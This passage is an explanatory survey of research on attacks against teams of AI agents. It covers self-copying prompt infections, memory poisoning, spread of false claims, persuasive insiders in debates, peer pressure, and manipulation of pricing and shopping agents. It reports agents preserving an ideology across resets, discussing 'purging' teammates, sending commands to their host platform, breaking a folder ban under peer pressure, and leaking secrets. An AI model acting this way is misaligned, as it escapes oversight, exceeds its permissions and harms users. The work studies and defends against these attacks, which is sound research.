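Lee and Tiwari (2024) demonstrated a text version of the attack in *Prompt Infection*, using agents that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The malicious prompt contains instructions to carry out the attacker's task and to repeat the prompt in messages to other agents. This version spreads only if the language model copies the prompt, which the model can refuse to do.

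*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested how readily newer models cooperate. Six agents worked through a list of coding tasks, shared their files, sent one another direct messages and kept notes in memory files. One agent started out infected, with standing instructions to hold an ideology and spread it. It could only send messages. Each agent had 30 turns.

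Another language model, Kimi K2.5, had refined these instructions over several generations, each time rewriting candidates and testing how well they spread. At the end of a run, a language model scored every agent's memory file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, meaning it clearly advocated the ideology.

The two benign ideologies were concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, and the two harmful ones were the dominance of a single country and the supremacy of AI over humans. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The benign ideas spread much more widely. Concern for AI welfare was an exception among DeepSeek V3.2 agents, apparently because they failed to write to their memory files.

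A benign idea can still ruin a team's work. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, agents that were supposed to be writing a coding toolkit designed software for translating whale calls instead. In the AI-supremacy runs with Gemini 3 Flash, agents edited startup files so that the ideology would survive a reset, and discussed "purging" teammates that hadn't adopted it. More harmful actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials an agent sent commands to the cloud platform that hosted the test.

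### Failure at the second hop

In those runs, the infected agent could message all five teammates directly. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried a communication graph in which it could message only one teammate, which could then message the other four. Adoption was low because the idea usually didn't get past the first teammate. The researchers had refined the ideas in the fully connected team, where an idea could score well without any teammate passing it on.

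This doesn't make chains of agents safe in general. The wrong-answer attack by He and colleagues worked best in a chain, but their attacker wrote new text for every message, so the attack didn't depend on agents copying its text.

Papadopoulos et al. built a longer chain to test whether an idea could spread further. Two agents met, exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had written to files. One file held the agent's standing instructions, which it could rewrite. Papadopoulos et al. borrowed this design from OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running personal agents.

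Many ideas in this chain kept spreading but lost their original meaning. One began as the claim that the agents owed their existence to American technology. Several hops later, it was a point about the Linux system their software ran on. The versions that survived best included an instruction for each agent to copy the text word for word.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then tested four instructions to act, ranging from saving a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's files. All four spread steadily on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows how often an infected agent infected the next one, and which of the two agents was responsible when it didn't.

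| Where the infected agent held the content | Share of later infections | Infected the next agent | Didn't pass it on | Next agent didn't adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Its standing instructions | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An agent reads its standing instructions at the start of every session, so it rarely misses content stored there. Agents that saved the content elsewhere often overlooked or ignored it. At these rates, an infected agent would have to meet about two others to keep the infection going if the content was in its standing instructions, or about six if it was in another file.

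### Resistance depends on the model and its instructions

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to all four instructions. Even when the researchers put one into its standing instructions, the model deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but less so when its standing instructions were blank. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, even though it had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team. A model's resistance to one kind of content therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another.

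Agents with a coding task spread the content less, mostly because the task distracted them from passing it on. Agents were also more suspicious when told they were on a social network. The strongest protection was a paragraph in the standing instructions that warned about "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves". It stopped almost all spread, even after the researchers refined new versions of the content against it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to clean up their files.

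This warning worked in the chain of paired agents, but Papadopoulos et al. didn't report the same test for the coding team. The warning also describes the pattern these attacks share, so it may do little against a plain false claim with no instruction to copy it.

Spread was also much harder in a more realistic setting. When agents communicated through posts on a simulated social network, the same refinement process failed to produce content that kept spreading, partly because unrelated posts diluted it. The only moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash, needed an installation script that overwrote the agent's standing instructions. Papadopoulos et al. also examined Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such content but no evidence that any was very successful. They consider the risk real but currently limited.

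### Carriers that agents exchange through their users

An attack can spread between agents that have no direct connection. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines this in personal assistants with private memories. Alice's assistant reads a report that contains an attack and saves part of it in memory. Later, Alice asks for a handover document, and the assistant writes the attack into it. Bob's assistant reads this document and repeats the process.

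Copying errors are a problem here too, since assistants summarise and paraphrase what they save. In the main experiments, the attacker solved this by instructing each assistant to send every new document through an outside service, which inserted a fresh copy of the full attack. The assistant only had to remember the attacker's goal and the instruction to use the service.

The simulated workplaces and households had 3 to 12 assistants each. An AI agent refined the attack separately for each target model, and the researchers then tested the attack on goals and tasks it had not been designed for. In the larger settings, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, in chains of up to eight hops. This is further evidence that newer models aren't automatically immune. Strict limits on outbound connections would block the service, and the attack would then depend on how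 faithfully the assistants copied it from memory.

### False claims that outlast their source

A false claim can spread without any instruction to repeat it if agents come to treat it as knowledge. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 540 invented claims and ten models. Each claim placed something in the wrong category, and the claims ranged from highly plausible to impossible.

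Some agents, called fabricators, had instructions to promote a claim. The others, called honest agents, only had to judge it. In each round, an agent searched a simulated web, considered its neighbours' messages and its own memory, stated whether it accepted the claim, and then updated its memory. Fabricators published supporting articles, and so did honest agents that had accepted the claim. Later searches could return these articles as if they were independent evidence.

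Up to 96.0% of honest agents accepted the fabricated claims. The communication graph affected how fast a claim spread, while the claim's plausibility and subject, and the group's size and make-up, affected how far it spread. The graph did little to contain the claims, probably because an agent anywhere in it can find a published article. Acceptance stayed high even when honest agents published nothing, so the fabricators' own output was largely enough to persuade them.

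Yu and colleagues then removed the fabricators but left their articles and the other agents' memories in place, and acceptance barely fell. In terms of the epidemic model, $\gamma$ was close to zero, so even a claim that rarely convinces anyone could keep spreading. Corrections worked better than general precautions given in advance, especially when they refuted the particular claim. At best, acceptance among the honest agents fell from 84.4% to 27.8%.

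These agents had little chance of finding a direct refutation, because the simulated web started with only general background pages. Real searches may be no better at refuting claims about something that doesn't exist. Yu et al. cite a 2026 investigation in which paid services posted articles across the web about an invented smart wristband, and several AI assistants then recommended it.

### Eighty agents in eight simulated towns

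Emergence AI, a New York startup, tested both planted instructions and false claims over a longer period. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), the experiment began on 29 June 2026 with eight identical simulated towns of ten agents each. Seven towns each ran on a single model: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Mistral Medium 3.5. The agents in the eighth ran on a mix of these models. The agents had more than 120 tools and could message one another, vote, run code and transfer money.

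All three attacks came through the agents' ordinary inboxes and the town noticeboard:

- **Day 4:** messages promised free credit and supplied code for the agents to run, first through links to an outside page and then in the message itself.
- **Day 10:** a false notice from the town hall said that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down leading AI projects, including the town.
- **Day 13:** a search tool let agents read one another's private diaries, and the announcement openly said that the access came from a hack.

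Techno-Science reports that no town withstood all three attacks. Some agents recognised the malicious instructions and warned their neighbours, but kept interacting with them. In every town affected by the false notice, some agents acted on it or published it before checking. Some malicious instructions also ended up in the agents' memories, and in one case agents reused a stored address about 46 hours later.

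According to the Bulgarian article *Нова притеснителна симулация*, the Grok town ended on day four because its agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy, so it never faced the later attacks. Every town was an attack target, with no untouched copy for comparison, so it is hard to know how much of the agents' wider misconduct, such as theft, the attacks caused. The stored address is better evidence of the attacks' effects, because the agents would not have had it without the attack.

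### Why short tests miss stored attacks

Memory can delay an attack's effects, and the agent may do unrelated work well in the meantime. A test of the simulated town that ended a day after the attack would have missed the second use of the address.

Suppose a false note about payment limits affects only payment tasks, and one session in ten includes such a task. A test with three later sessions has a 27% chance of including at least one payment task, while a test with 30 has a 96% chance. Longer tests are therefore more likely to trigger the note, but an attacker can choose a rarer trigger.

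Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attack sequences. In the study, attacks that waited for a trigger or changed the agent's behaviour slowly could pass checks of individual steps, and their effects appeared only in later interactions.

A tester can shorten the wait by reading the agent's memory, but agents don't always act on what they save. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested agents with malicious emails and calendar invitations in 16 scenarios. The agents saved the malicious content in 98% of cases on average and later acted on it in about 60%. Counting saved items would therefore overstate the harm, and watching only the first session would miss any harm that occurs in later ones.

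The user may also see nothing unusual. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes emails that make an assistant save a false note without mentioning it in its reply. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the assistant saved the note, hid it and was influenced by it in a later session. With the assistant working in the background, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of runs for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% for an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each test involved one assistant and started with the email already in its inbox, so the figures don't account for spam filters.

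## How one agent or input can sway a group decision

Teams of agents often decide by discussion, in which each agent gives an answer, reads the others' answers and revises its own. An attacker may be able to change the outcome with just one agent that never revises its answer, without needing a self-copying idea.

### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple version of such a discussion in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974). Each agent holds a number, such as an estimated price. In every round, it replaces this number with a weighted average of everyone's numbers:

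$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If every agent can influence every other, directly or indirectly, and gives some weight to its own number, the group converges on a single value.

Suppose three honest agents start at 0 and a fourth starts at 100. If all four average the four values equally, they reach 25 after one round and stay there. But suppose an attacker controls the fourth agent and makes it report 100 in every round. The honest agents' value then follows

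$$x(t+1) = \frac{3x(t) + 100}{4}, \qquad x(t) = 100\left[1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^t\right].$$

Three of the four agents start at 0. Their value rises to 25 after one round, 43.75 after two, about 76 after five and about 94 after ten, and it approaches 100 in the long run.

Further discussion makes this worse because the honest agents count the attacker's report again in every round, although it contains no new evidence. From the second round on, the report also affects them indirectly, because each honest agent treats another's answer of 25 as a separate opinion, even though the 25 came entirely from the attacker. If the group had voted before any discussion, 0 would have won by three votes to one.

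A larger group slows the drift but doesn't stop it. With 99 honest agents, the honest value is only about 10 after ten rounds, but it passes 50 after 69 rounds. Agents that discarded the most extreme report before averaging would stay at 0 in this example. Agents can also limit the drift by continuing to give weight to their own evidence. If each honest agent gives half its weight to its original value and half to the group's average, the honest value never rises above 20.

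The averaging model is still useful, even though language-model agents don't calculate averages and an answer to an exam question isn't a number that can move gradually. It predicts that accuracy will fall from round to round when one agent refuses to change its answer, and that adding honest agents will help only for a while.

An agent that rarely changes its answer can sway a group without being malicious. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models debated what was wrong with the plants in a set of images. Grok-4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three. Even so, its reasoning was the stated cause of 324 verdict changes by another model, Qwen-VL.

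### One persuasive agent in a debate

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, put an adversary into three-agent debates. They gave it a wrong answer, told it to convince the others, and reminded it after each round not to change its mind. The agents first answered a question separately, then read one another's answers and revised their own. After three rounds, a majority vote decided the group's answer. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law.

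The accuracy of the group's vote fell by 10% to almost 40%. Some of this drop would happen without any persuasion, because the adversary always votes for a wrong answer, so the correct answer wins only if both honest agents choose it. But individual honest agents also became less accurate, by up to 30%, and the vote became less accurate as the debates went on. With GPT-3.5 on general-knowledge questions, the vote's accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points between the first round and the last, while agreement with the adversary rose by about 28 points.

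GPT-4o resisted the adversary best of the five models tested, which also included three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Its agreement with the adversary fell during the debates on all four sets of questions. On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 2.6 points during an ordinary attack, but fell by 5 points when the adversary wrote several arguments each time and another model picked the most convincing one. Adding more agents or rounds made little difference to the attack.

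Training can make an insider much more persuasive. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an insider by having it practice against a simulation of its teammates. It then debated difficult exam questions with three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B. Ju et al. scored only the honest agents' answers, so the insider's vote couldn't affect the result. Without an insider, the honest agents got 69% of their answers right. An untrained insider reduced this to 61%, the strongest persuader from earlier work to 43%, and Ju et al.'s trained insider to 25%. The insider's model had less than half as many parameters as the honest agents' model, so an attacker doesn't need the more capable agent.

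The insider's learned tactics included presenting derivations that seemed to lead to the wrong answer and claiming that the group had already agreed on it. With the second tactic, the insider pretends to have the support that the fixed agent in DeGroot's model gains only gradually. A language model that read each debate and tried to name the insider was right in 13% of cases, compared with 59% when the insider was the strongest earlier persuader. The model also accused someone in about 20% of debates that had no insider, so its accusations were weak evidence.

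Filters on incoming messages recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Training the honest agents to keep the answer they would have given without the insider worked far better, much like giving more weight to one's own evidence in the averaging example. Accuracy rose to 69% under attack and rose slightly, to 71%, without one, so the training didn't make the agents too stubborn to benefit from debate. Ju and colleagues didn't let the insider train again against the hardened agents. When Xue and colleagues allowed this in their experiment with message filters, the attacker regained much of its effect.

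The insider's position in the communication graph matters too. In a second task, the honest agents only had to gather at the same point on a line within ten rounds. They managed this in 46% of games without an insider and 14% with an insider that could message them all. The insider did less damage when it could reach only two of them. It had no effect when it was at the end of a chain, or when its only contact was a stubborn agent at the centre of the group. The results also depended on which model the honest agents used, and the attack failed against Gemma-3-12B.

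### Attacking a group through one known member

An attacker outside a group of agents can influence it only through what the agents read. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assume in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* that the attacker has full access to one agent's model but knows nothing about the others. In their main test, the agents had to agree whether a request was harmful or safe. The attacker added a string of characters to a harmful request to try to make the group call it safe.

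A string that fools the known agent when it acts alone often fails in a group, because the other agents disagree and the fooled agent changes its answer. Liu et al.'s method, M-Spoiler, therefore simulates the debate. One copy of the known model plays the target, and a second plays a stubborn opponent that insists the request is harmful. A third copy picks the most stubborn of the opponent's replies. The attacker then searches for a string that keeps the target answering "safe" throughout the debate. The search gives the first round more weight than the second because early answers tend to set the direction of the debate. If this works, the target behaves much like the fixed agent in DeGroot's model.

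The table shows the results when the known agent ran on Qwen2 and debated one partner. The last two columns are derived from the share of trials in which the pair failed to reach the right answer.

| Partner | Both say "safe", string designed for Qwen2 alone | Both say "safe", M-Spoiler | No agreement, M-Spoiler | Both say "harmful", M-Spoiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen2 | 95.8% | 98.6% | 0% | 1.4% |
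| Llama 3 | 72.9% | 96.5% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Llama 2 | 25.7% | 57.6% | 37.5% | 4.9% |
| Mistral | 15.3% | 20.1% | 29.9% | 50.0% |
| Guanaco | 6.9% | 15.3% | 19.4% | 65.3% |
| Vicuna | 6.6% | 7.6% | 13.9% | 78.5% |

Without an attack, these pairs wrongly agreed on "safe" in at most 2.5% of trials. The attacked model was the same in every row, so the spread from 7.6% to 98.6% comes from the partner. With Vicuna as the partner, the pair agreed on the right answer in more than three quarters of trials, so Vicuna probably persuaded the attacked agent to change its answer. Vicuna isn't more advanced than Llama 3, which came out a year later and almost always accepted the wrong answer.

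The outcome also depends on which member of a pair the attacker knows. An attacked Qwen2 agent swayed Llama 3 in 96.5% of trials, but an attacked Llama 3 agent swayed Qwen2 in only 20.1%. An attacker who knows only one agent therefore can't predict how well the attack will work on the group. For the same reason, a defender can't assume that a second agent will be a good check on the first.

The arguments that persuaded the partners were often poor. Ten people who read a sample of them almost never agreed that a harmful request was safe, but they agreed with the wrong answer nearly 30% of the time when judging whether two questions meant the same thing.

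More partners made the attack less effective. With Llama 3 agents as partners, M-Spoiler's success rate fell from 96.5% with one partner to 64.6% with two, 35.4% with five and 9.4% with 100. Groups of three or more decided by majority vote, and each agent read only one randomly chosen reply from the others, so in a large group few agents would have read the attacked agent's argument directly.

When a third of the agents ran on the attacked model, however, the attack's success rate rose with group size, from 57.5% in a group of three to 72.5% in a group of 15. Extra agents therefore offer little protection if the same string misleads many of them, as it might in a team that runs many copies of one model.

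Most of these models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and dated from 2023 or 2024. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 still gave way to the attacked Qwen2 agent in 89.6% of trials.

### Majorities and authority without an attacker

Groups of agents can also converge on one choice when nobody is trying to mislead them. PsyPost's *artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes an experiment in which each of 50 agents started with one of two meaningless options. An agent could read a list of the others' current choices and then choose again. No agent was told to conform, but groups running on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both older models, reached complete agreement. Because the options were meaningless, the agents had only the others' choices to go on.

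*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes group decisions in which the majority could be wrong. In one test, well-known outlets had widely spread a false news story, while the correction appeared only in specialist sources. Seven agents searched quickly and gave most weight to a source's authority and popularity, while three searched more carefully. A separate summary agent gave a verdict in each of five rounds, and the last verdict counted as the group's decision.

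The agents as a group leaned towards believing the story in nine of ten runs, and their final verdict was "true" in six. This is weak evidence that the majority's size caused the error, because Huang et al. didn't repeat the test with the careful agents in the majority. The seven fast agents also relied on the same kind of source, so their agreement added little to what one of them had found.

A second test did vary the majority. A new smartphone was overheating, and a moderator had to choose between slowing down its processor and repairing a software fault. The repair was the right solution. Analysts who had read customer reviews favoured slowing the processor, while engineers who had examined the fault favoured the repair. Huang and colleagues ran each combination of majority and initial preference four times.

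When the moderator initially favoured the repair but faced seven analysts and three engineers, it switched to the wrong solution in all four runs. It switched to the right one in three of four runs when it initially favoured slowing the processor but faced seven engineers and three analysts. The moderator had no instruction to follow the majority, but it usually did, whether the majority was right or wrong. In the runs with the wrong majority, only half of its judgments across the discussion backed that majority, so much of the shift happened during the discussion, as in DeGroot's model. Four runs per combination are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

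Authority had a stronger effect in a test where five agents handled a medical case in sequence. The second agent proposed a treatment that followed clinical guidelines, and the third, playing a biased senior clinician, proposed a worse one. The fourth checked for errors such as allergies and wrong doses, and the fifth wrote the final plan. In ten runs that didn't mention the clinician's status, the final plan was always the right one. In ten others, the last two agents' instructions described the clinician as highly experienced but added that authorities can be wrong, and the final plan was always the worse one.

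Only the description of the clinician changed, so it must have caused the difference. But the ten identical results probably reflect one case repeated ten times, so they don't show that agents always defer to authority. The fourth agent also had a narrow job, which gave it little reason to question the choice of treatment. The result suggests that an attacker could sway the decision more by controlling a trusted agent, or the text that describes it as trusted, than by making a good argument.

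### Arguments compared with changes of mind

Persuasive arguments don't always work, and can backfire. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa, a researcher at the security company Check Point, describes an experiment on this that the company published in October 2026. The experiment followed a 2026 evaluation in which agents copied their peers' conduct even though they recognised it as out of scope.

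Check Point asked an agent to write a report for a finance team. The agent's instructions banned it from opening a folder that held a file the report needed, so it could comply only by saying it was stuck and asking for help. Before each step, the agent read messages from ten teammates. The researchers had written these messages in advance, which let them repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. Each series of runs had its own baseline.

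| What the teammates did | Baseline | Agent opened the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the ban had been lifted | 33% | 11% |
| Argued that the benefits outweighed the cost | 33% | 9% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 33% | 17% |
| One agreed with the rule, then broke it | 33% | 48% |
| Four agreed with the rule, then broke it | 44% | 74% |
| Eight agreed with the rule, then broke it | 44% | 98% |

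Direct pressure seemed to make the agent defend the rule more firmly. The teammates who changed their minds didn't ask it to do anything and gave no reasons. Laurmaa suggests that a change of mind looks like a sign of new information, while pushing for a violation from the start is easier to recognise as pressure.

When the agent explained why it had opened the folder, it referred to an unverified message that the ban had been lifted, which also fits this explanation. If eight colleagues accept a ban and then ignore it, it is reasonable to conclude that the ban has ended. The agent may therefore have made a sensible inference from false evidence rather than given in to peer pressure. But it gave no explanation in about 90% of the more than 400 violations that followed a teammate's change of mind, and it never named a teammate as a reason.

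The experiment used one scenario and one model, which Check Point didn't name. @IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた* cautions against applying the 98% figure to other agents or workplaces. Check Point had also adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, which made it easy to sway the agent toward either breaking or following the rule. The company sells a product that blocks such actions, so it has an interest in the result.

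Because the teammates were scripted, the experiment couldn't show whether one change of mind would set off others. A chain reaction would require each change of mind to produce more than one further violation, and the estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. In the main series, each change of mind raised the violation rate by about 7 percentage points, which would produce about 0.7 further violations in a group of ten similar agents. In the test with a single change of mind, the rate rose by 15 points, which would produce 1.5 further violations.

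Other recent tests suggest that direct requests from peers can sway an agent. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports on a study of six recent models in simulated organisations in *승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개*. The researchers varied three influences: a peer who urged the agent to skip safety steps, memories of earlier exceptions, and a superior's order to act now and get approval later. The agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5% of cases with none of these influences, 60.1% with two, and 50.3% with all three. These figures don't isolate the effect of the peer, who may have mattered less than the superior.

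HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* describes a test in which nine models, including GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, had to fix a software fault and keep an access token secret. On a forum, 24 other agents demanded the token and asked the tested agent to run an installation script in return for help. The tested agents posted the token in 15% of 181 trials and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on an ordinary help forum. Most of the leaked tokens came from the DeepSeek model and GLM-5.3. Unlike Check Point's scripted teammates, the forum agents offered help that the tested agent needed, which may be why asking directly worked.

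## Manipulation of negotiation, task allocation and pricing

Agents that divide up work or trade often communicate through a single number. A robot's bid for a job can summarize its distance, battery level and workload. A shop's price reflects its costs and the demand it expects, and an opening offer gives some indication of what a buyer would pay. These numbers usually come without reasons that other agents could examine, as they could in a debate. One false input can therefore change the choices of agents whose own information is accurate.

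### A false bid in an auction for jobs

Suppose three robots divide up delivery jobs by auction. Each robot bids its distance to the job, the lowest bid wins, and robots travel one unit per minute. Robot A is 9 units from the first job, B is 4 and C is 6, so B wins and arrives after four minutes. If an attacker spoofs A's position signal so that A calculates a distance of 2, A bids 2 and wins, but arrives after nine minutes. Every robot followed the rules, and A's bid looked normal.

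With a single job, the size of the false reading limits the damage. The attacker lowered A's bid by 7, so A could only beat a robot that was less than 7 units closer, and the delay had to be shorter than seven minutes. (It was five.)

This limit no longer holds when there are more jobs. Suppose each robot can take one job, and a second job is 3 units from A, 8 from B and 7 from C. Without the attack, B takes the first job and A the second, and they travel 7 units in total. With the attack, A is busy with the first job, so C wins the second with a bid of 7, even though C had no false reading. The total rises to 16 units, an increase of 9 from an error of 7.

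Some auctions use payment rules that make honest bidding the best strategy for a selfish bidder. Those rules wouldn't help here, because A bid honestly but was wrong about its own position. The auctioneer would need a second source for A's position, such as a ceiling camera, or would have to notice afterwards that A's arrival times don't match its bids.

### Changing how a rival reads the market

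Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, studied a firm that tampers with the market information reaching a rival's pricing agent. The firm might, for example, control a service that formats price data or supplies market commentary, but it can't alter the agent's model or standing instructions.

In the simulation, two or three firms sell similar products that cost $1.00 each to supply. In each of 300 rounds, language-model agents read the recent prices and their own profits, then all set new prices at once. Firm $i$'s share of the customers is

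$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1+\sum_j e^{(2-p_j)/0.25}},$$

so a firm that undercuts its rivals quickly gains customers. Its profit is $(p_i - 1)q_i$. With two firms, the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium, at which neither firm gains by changing its own price) is about $1.47. Two firms that acted as a cartel would charge about $1.92.

Lee and Park summarise each run with a profit index,

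$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^{NE}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{NE}},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit of all the firms over the last 50 rounds, $\pi^{NE}$ is the competitive profit and $\pi^{M}$ is the cartel profit. An index of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means cartel profits. With two firms, $\pi^{NE}$ is 0.2229 and $\pi^{M}$ is 0.3375, so firms that make no profit at all score about -1.95. Anything lower means that they are selling below cost.

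The attacker made one of three kinds of change:

- **Format:** a price of 1.47 appears as "147 cents", in words, or with a note comparing it to the market average.
- **Order:** the firms appear in a different order in the price history.
- **Commentary:** the agent receives an extra sentence about the market, for example that demand is weakening.

Lee and Park treat all three as changes in presentation. That description fits the first two, apart from some rounding, but the third, a report of weakening demand, is false because demand in the simulation never changes. The agents could have ignored the report, since they already had the figures that determined demand.

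The comment about weakening demand did the most damage. The table shows the index with two firms. The first nine models are open-weight models from 2024.

| Model | No attack | False comment | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | -1.75 | -2.47 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | -0.53 | -1.92 | 1.39 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | -1.45 | -1.90 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | -1.60 | -1.94 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | -1.19 | -3.95 | 2.76 |
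| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.05 | -1.83 | 1.88 |
| Mistral 7B | -1.08 | -3.78 | 2.70 |
| Gemma-2 9B | -0.15 | -3.84 | 3.69 |
| Gemma-2 27B | -1.85 | -1.89 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | -1.95 | 2.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | -1.88 | 2.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | -0.41 | 1.13 |

In the worst case, Gemma-2 9B, the index fell from -0.151 to -3.838, and the average profit per firm fell from 0.21 to -0.22 per round.

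Lee and Park conclude that larger models are not consistently safer. Among the Qwen models, for example, profit fell most for the second smallest. But the size of the fall depends partly on how much profit there was to lose. Profit hardly changed for Gemma-2 27B because its firms were making almost none to begin with. Final profits show a clearer pattern. The four smallest open-weight models all ended up selling below cost, while the larger ones stopped at roughly zero profit, which gives the firm some financial protection but does not protect its judgement.

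Changing the format or order had smaller and less predictable effects, and sometimes raised profits. For Llama-3.1 8B, the index rose by an average of 1.28 with changed formats and 0.99 with a changed order. These figures are unreliable because, without any attack, the same model scored -1.19 in the main runs and 0.79 in a separate set with the same settings, a larger difference than either effect. The false comment caused a large fall in both sets. Neutral sentences inserted in the same place had much less effect, so the fall came mainly from the comment's content.

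### How the price cut spreads

The attacker altered only one firm's information, but the other firms could see that firm's prices. With two firms, the untouched firm's average price moved 83% to 99% as much as the target's. With three firms, the range was 65% to 99%.

Some of this is sensible, since a firm whose rival cuts its price usually does best to cut its own a little, though not below cost. Lee and Park's equations imply that, near the competitive price, the best response to a small cut by a single rival is a cut about 42% as large. The formula holds only for small changes, so the comparison is rough, but the untouched agents seem to have followed their rival's price much further than was in their interest.

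The attacker is one of the competing firms, so it is likely to lose money too. The attack could still pay off if it drove the rival out of business, but firms in the simulation cannot leave the market.

### Two defences for pricing agents

Lee and Park's first defence deletes lines labelled as market signals from the agent's input, strips out notes and dollar signs, and converts cents to dollars. This raised Gemma-2 9B's index under the false comment from -3.84 to 0.36, and GPT-4o's from -1.88 to 0.08, compared with 0.61 without an attack. The defence worked so well partly because the false comment always carried the same label. It doesn't convert prices written in words or restore the order of the firms, and it would delete true news about demand.

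The second defence limits the agent's prices, both through its instructions and through software that enforces them. The agent must price at or above cost, change its price by no more than 15% per round, and stay between $1.00 and $2.50. Under the false comment, the four smallest models still scored between -1.70 and -1.89, which is close to zero profit. The 15% limit barely slows the fall, because a price can drop from $1.47 to $1.00 in three rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with this defence (-1.09) than without it (-0.41).

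The price limits also bring profits close to those of a cartel even when there is no attack. With the defence on and no attack, the index was 0.84 for Qwen-2.5 7B and 0.90 for Gemma-2 9B. Customers would pay for this protection whether or not anyone attacked, which would worry a competition regulator.

Lee and Park also trained simple classifiers on four models' internal activations. The classifiers separated attacked inputs from clean ones almost perfectly, but they had been trained on those same sentences, and they can't distinguish a false comment from a true one.

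### False claims in shop descriptions

Sellers can also target the agents that buy from them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents represent restaurants or building contractors. An assistant searches for businesses, asks about prices and amenities, receives proposals and pays for one. Its task is to meet all of the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

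Some businesses put manipulative text in their own descriptions. They used fake credentials, such as restaurant awards; invented reviews and popularity figures; scare stories about competitors; or planted instructions, in either a basic version or a stronger one framed as an emergency. Bansal and colleagues measured how many payments these businesses received.

| Assistant's model | Credentials, reviews and scare stories | Planted instructions |
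|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulator | Often all payments to the manipulator |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially for fake credentials and reviews | Often all payments to the manipulator |

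Qwen3-14B paid manipulators very little, but only because it often failed to complete a purchase, so an attack success rate would have made it look robust to manipulation.

Assistants running on every model favored the first proposal they received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never choosing the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was the hardest to fool with false claims, took the first proposal every time in some conditions. A business could exploit this without manipulation by replying fastest. An attacker on the message channel could get the same result without sending false information by delaying competitors' replies.

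Taking the first proposal does no harm if the proposals are equally good, but Bansal and colleagues argue that it would shut out better offers that arrive later. Another of their tests fits this argument. When the first search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses, and a longer list makes it more likely that an early proposal comes from a business that is a poor match.

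### Agents that deceive other agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, researchers wrote the false claims. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) tested whether newer models make such claims themselves when they trade second-hand goods for their users. Each market had 100 agents and ran for 30 simulated days. Wang and colleagues then gave 20 of the agents the model being tested and ran the market for another week. The simulator recorded each item's owner and condition, so they could check sellers' claims against the facts.

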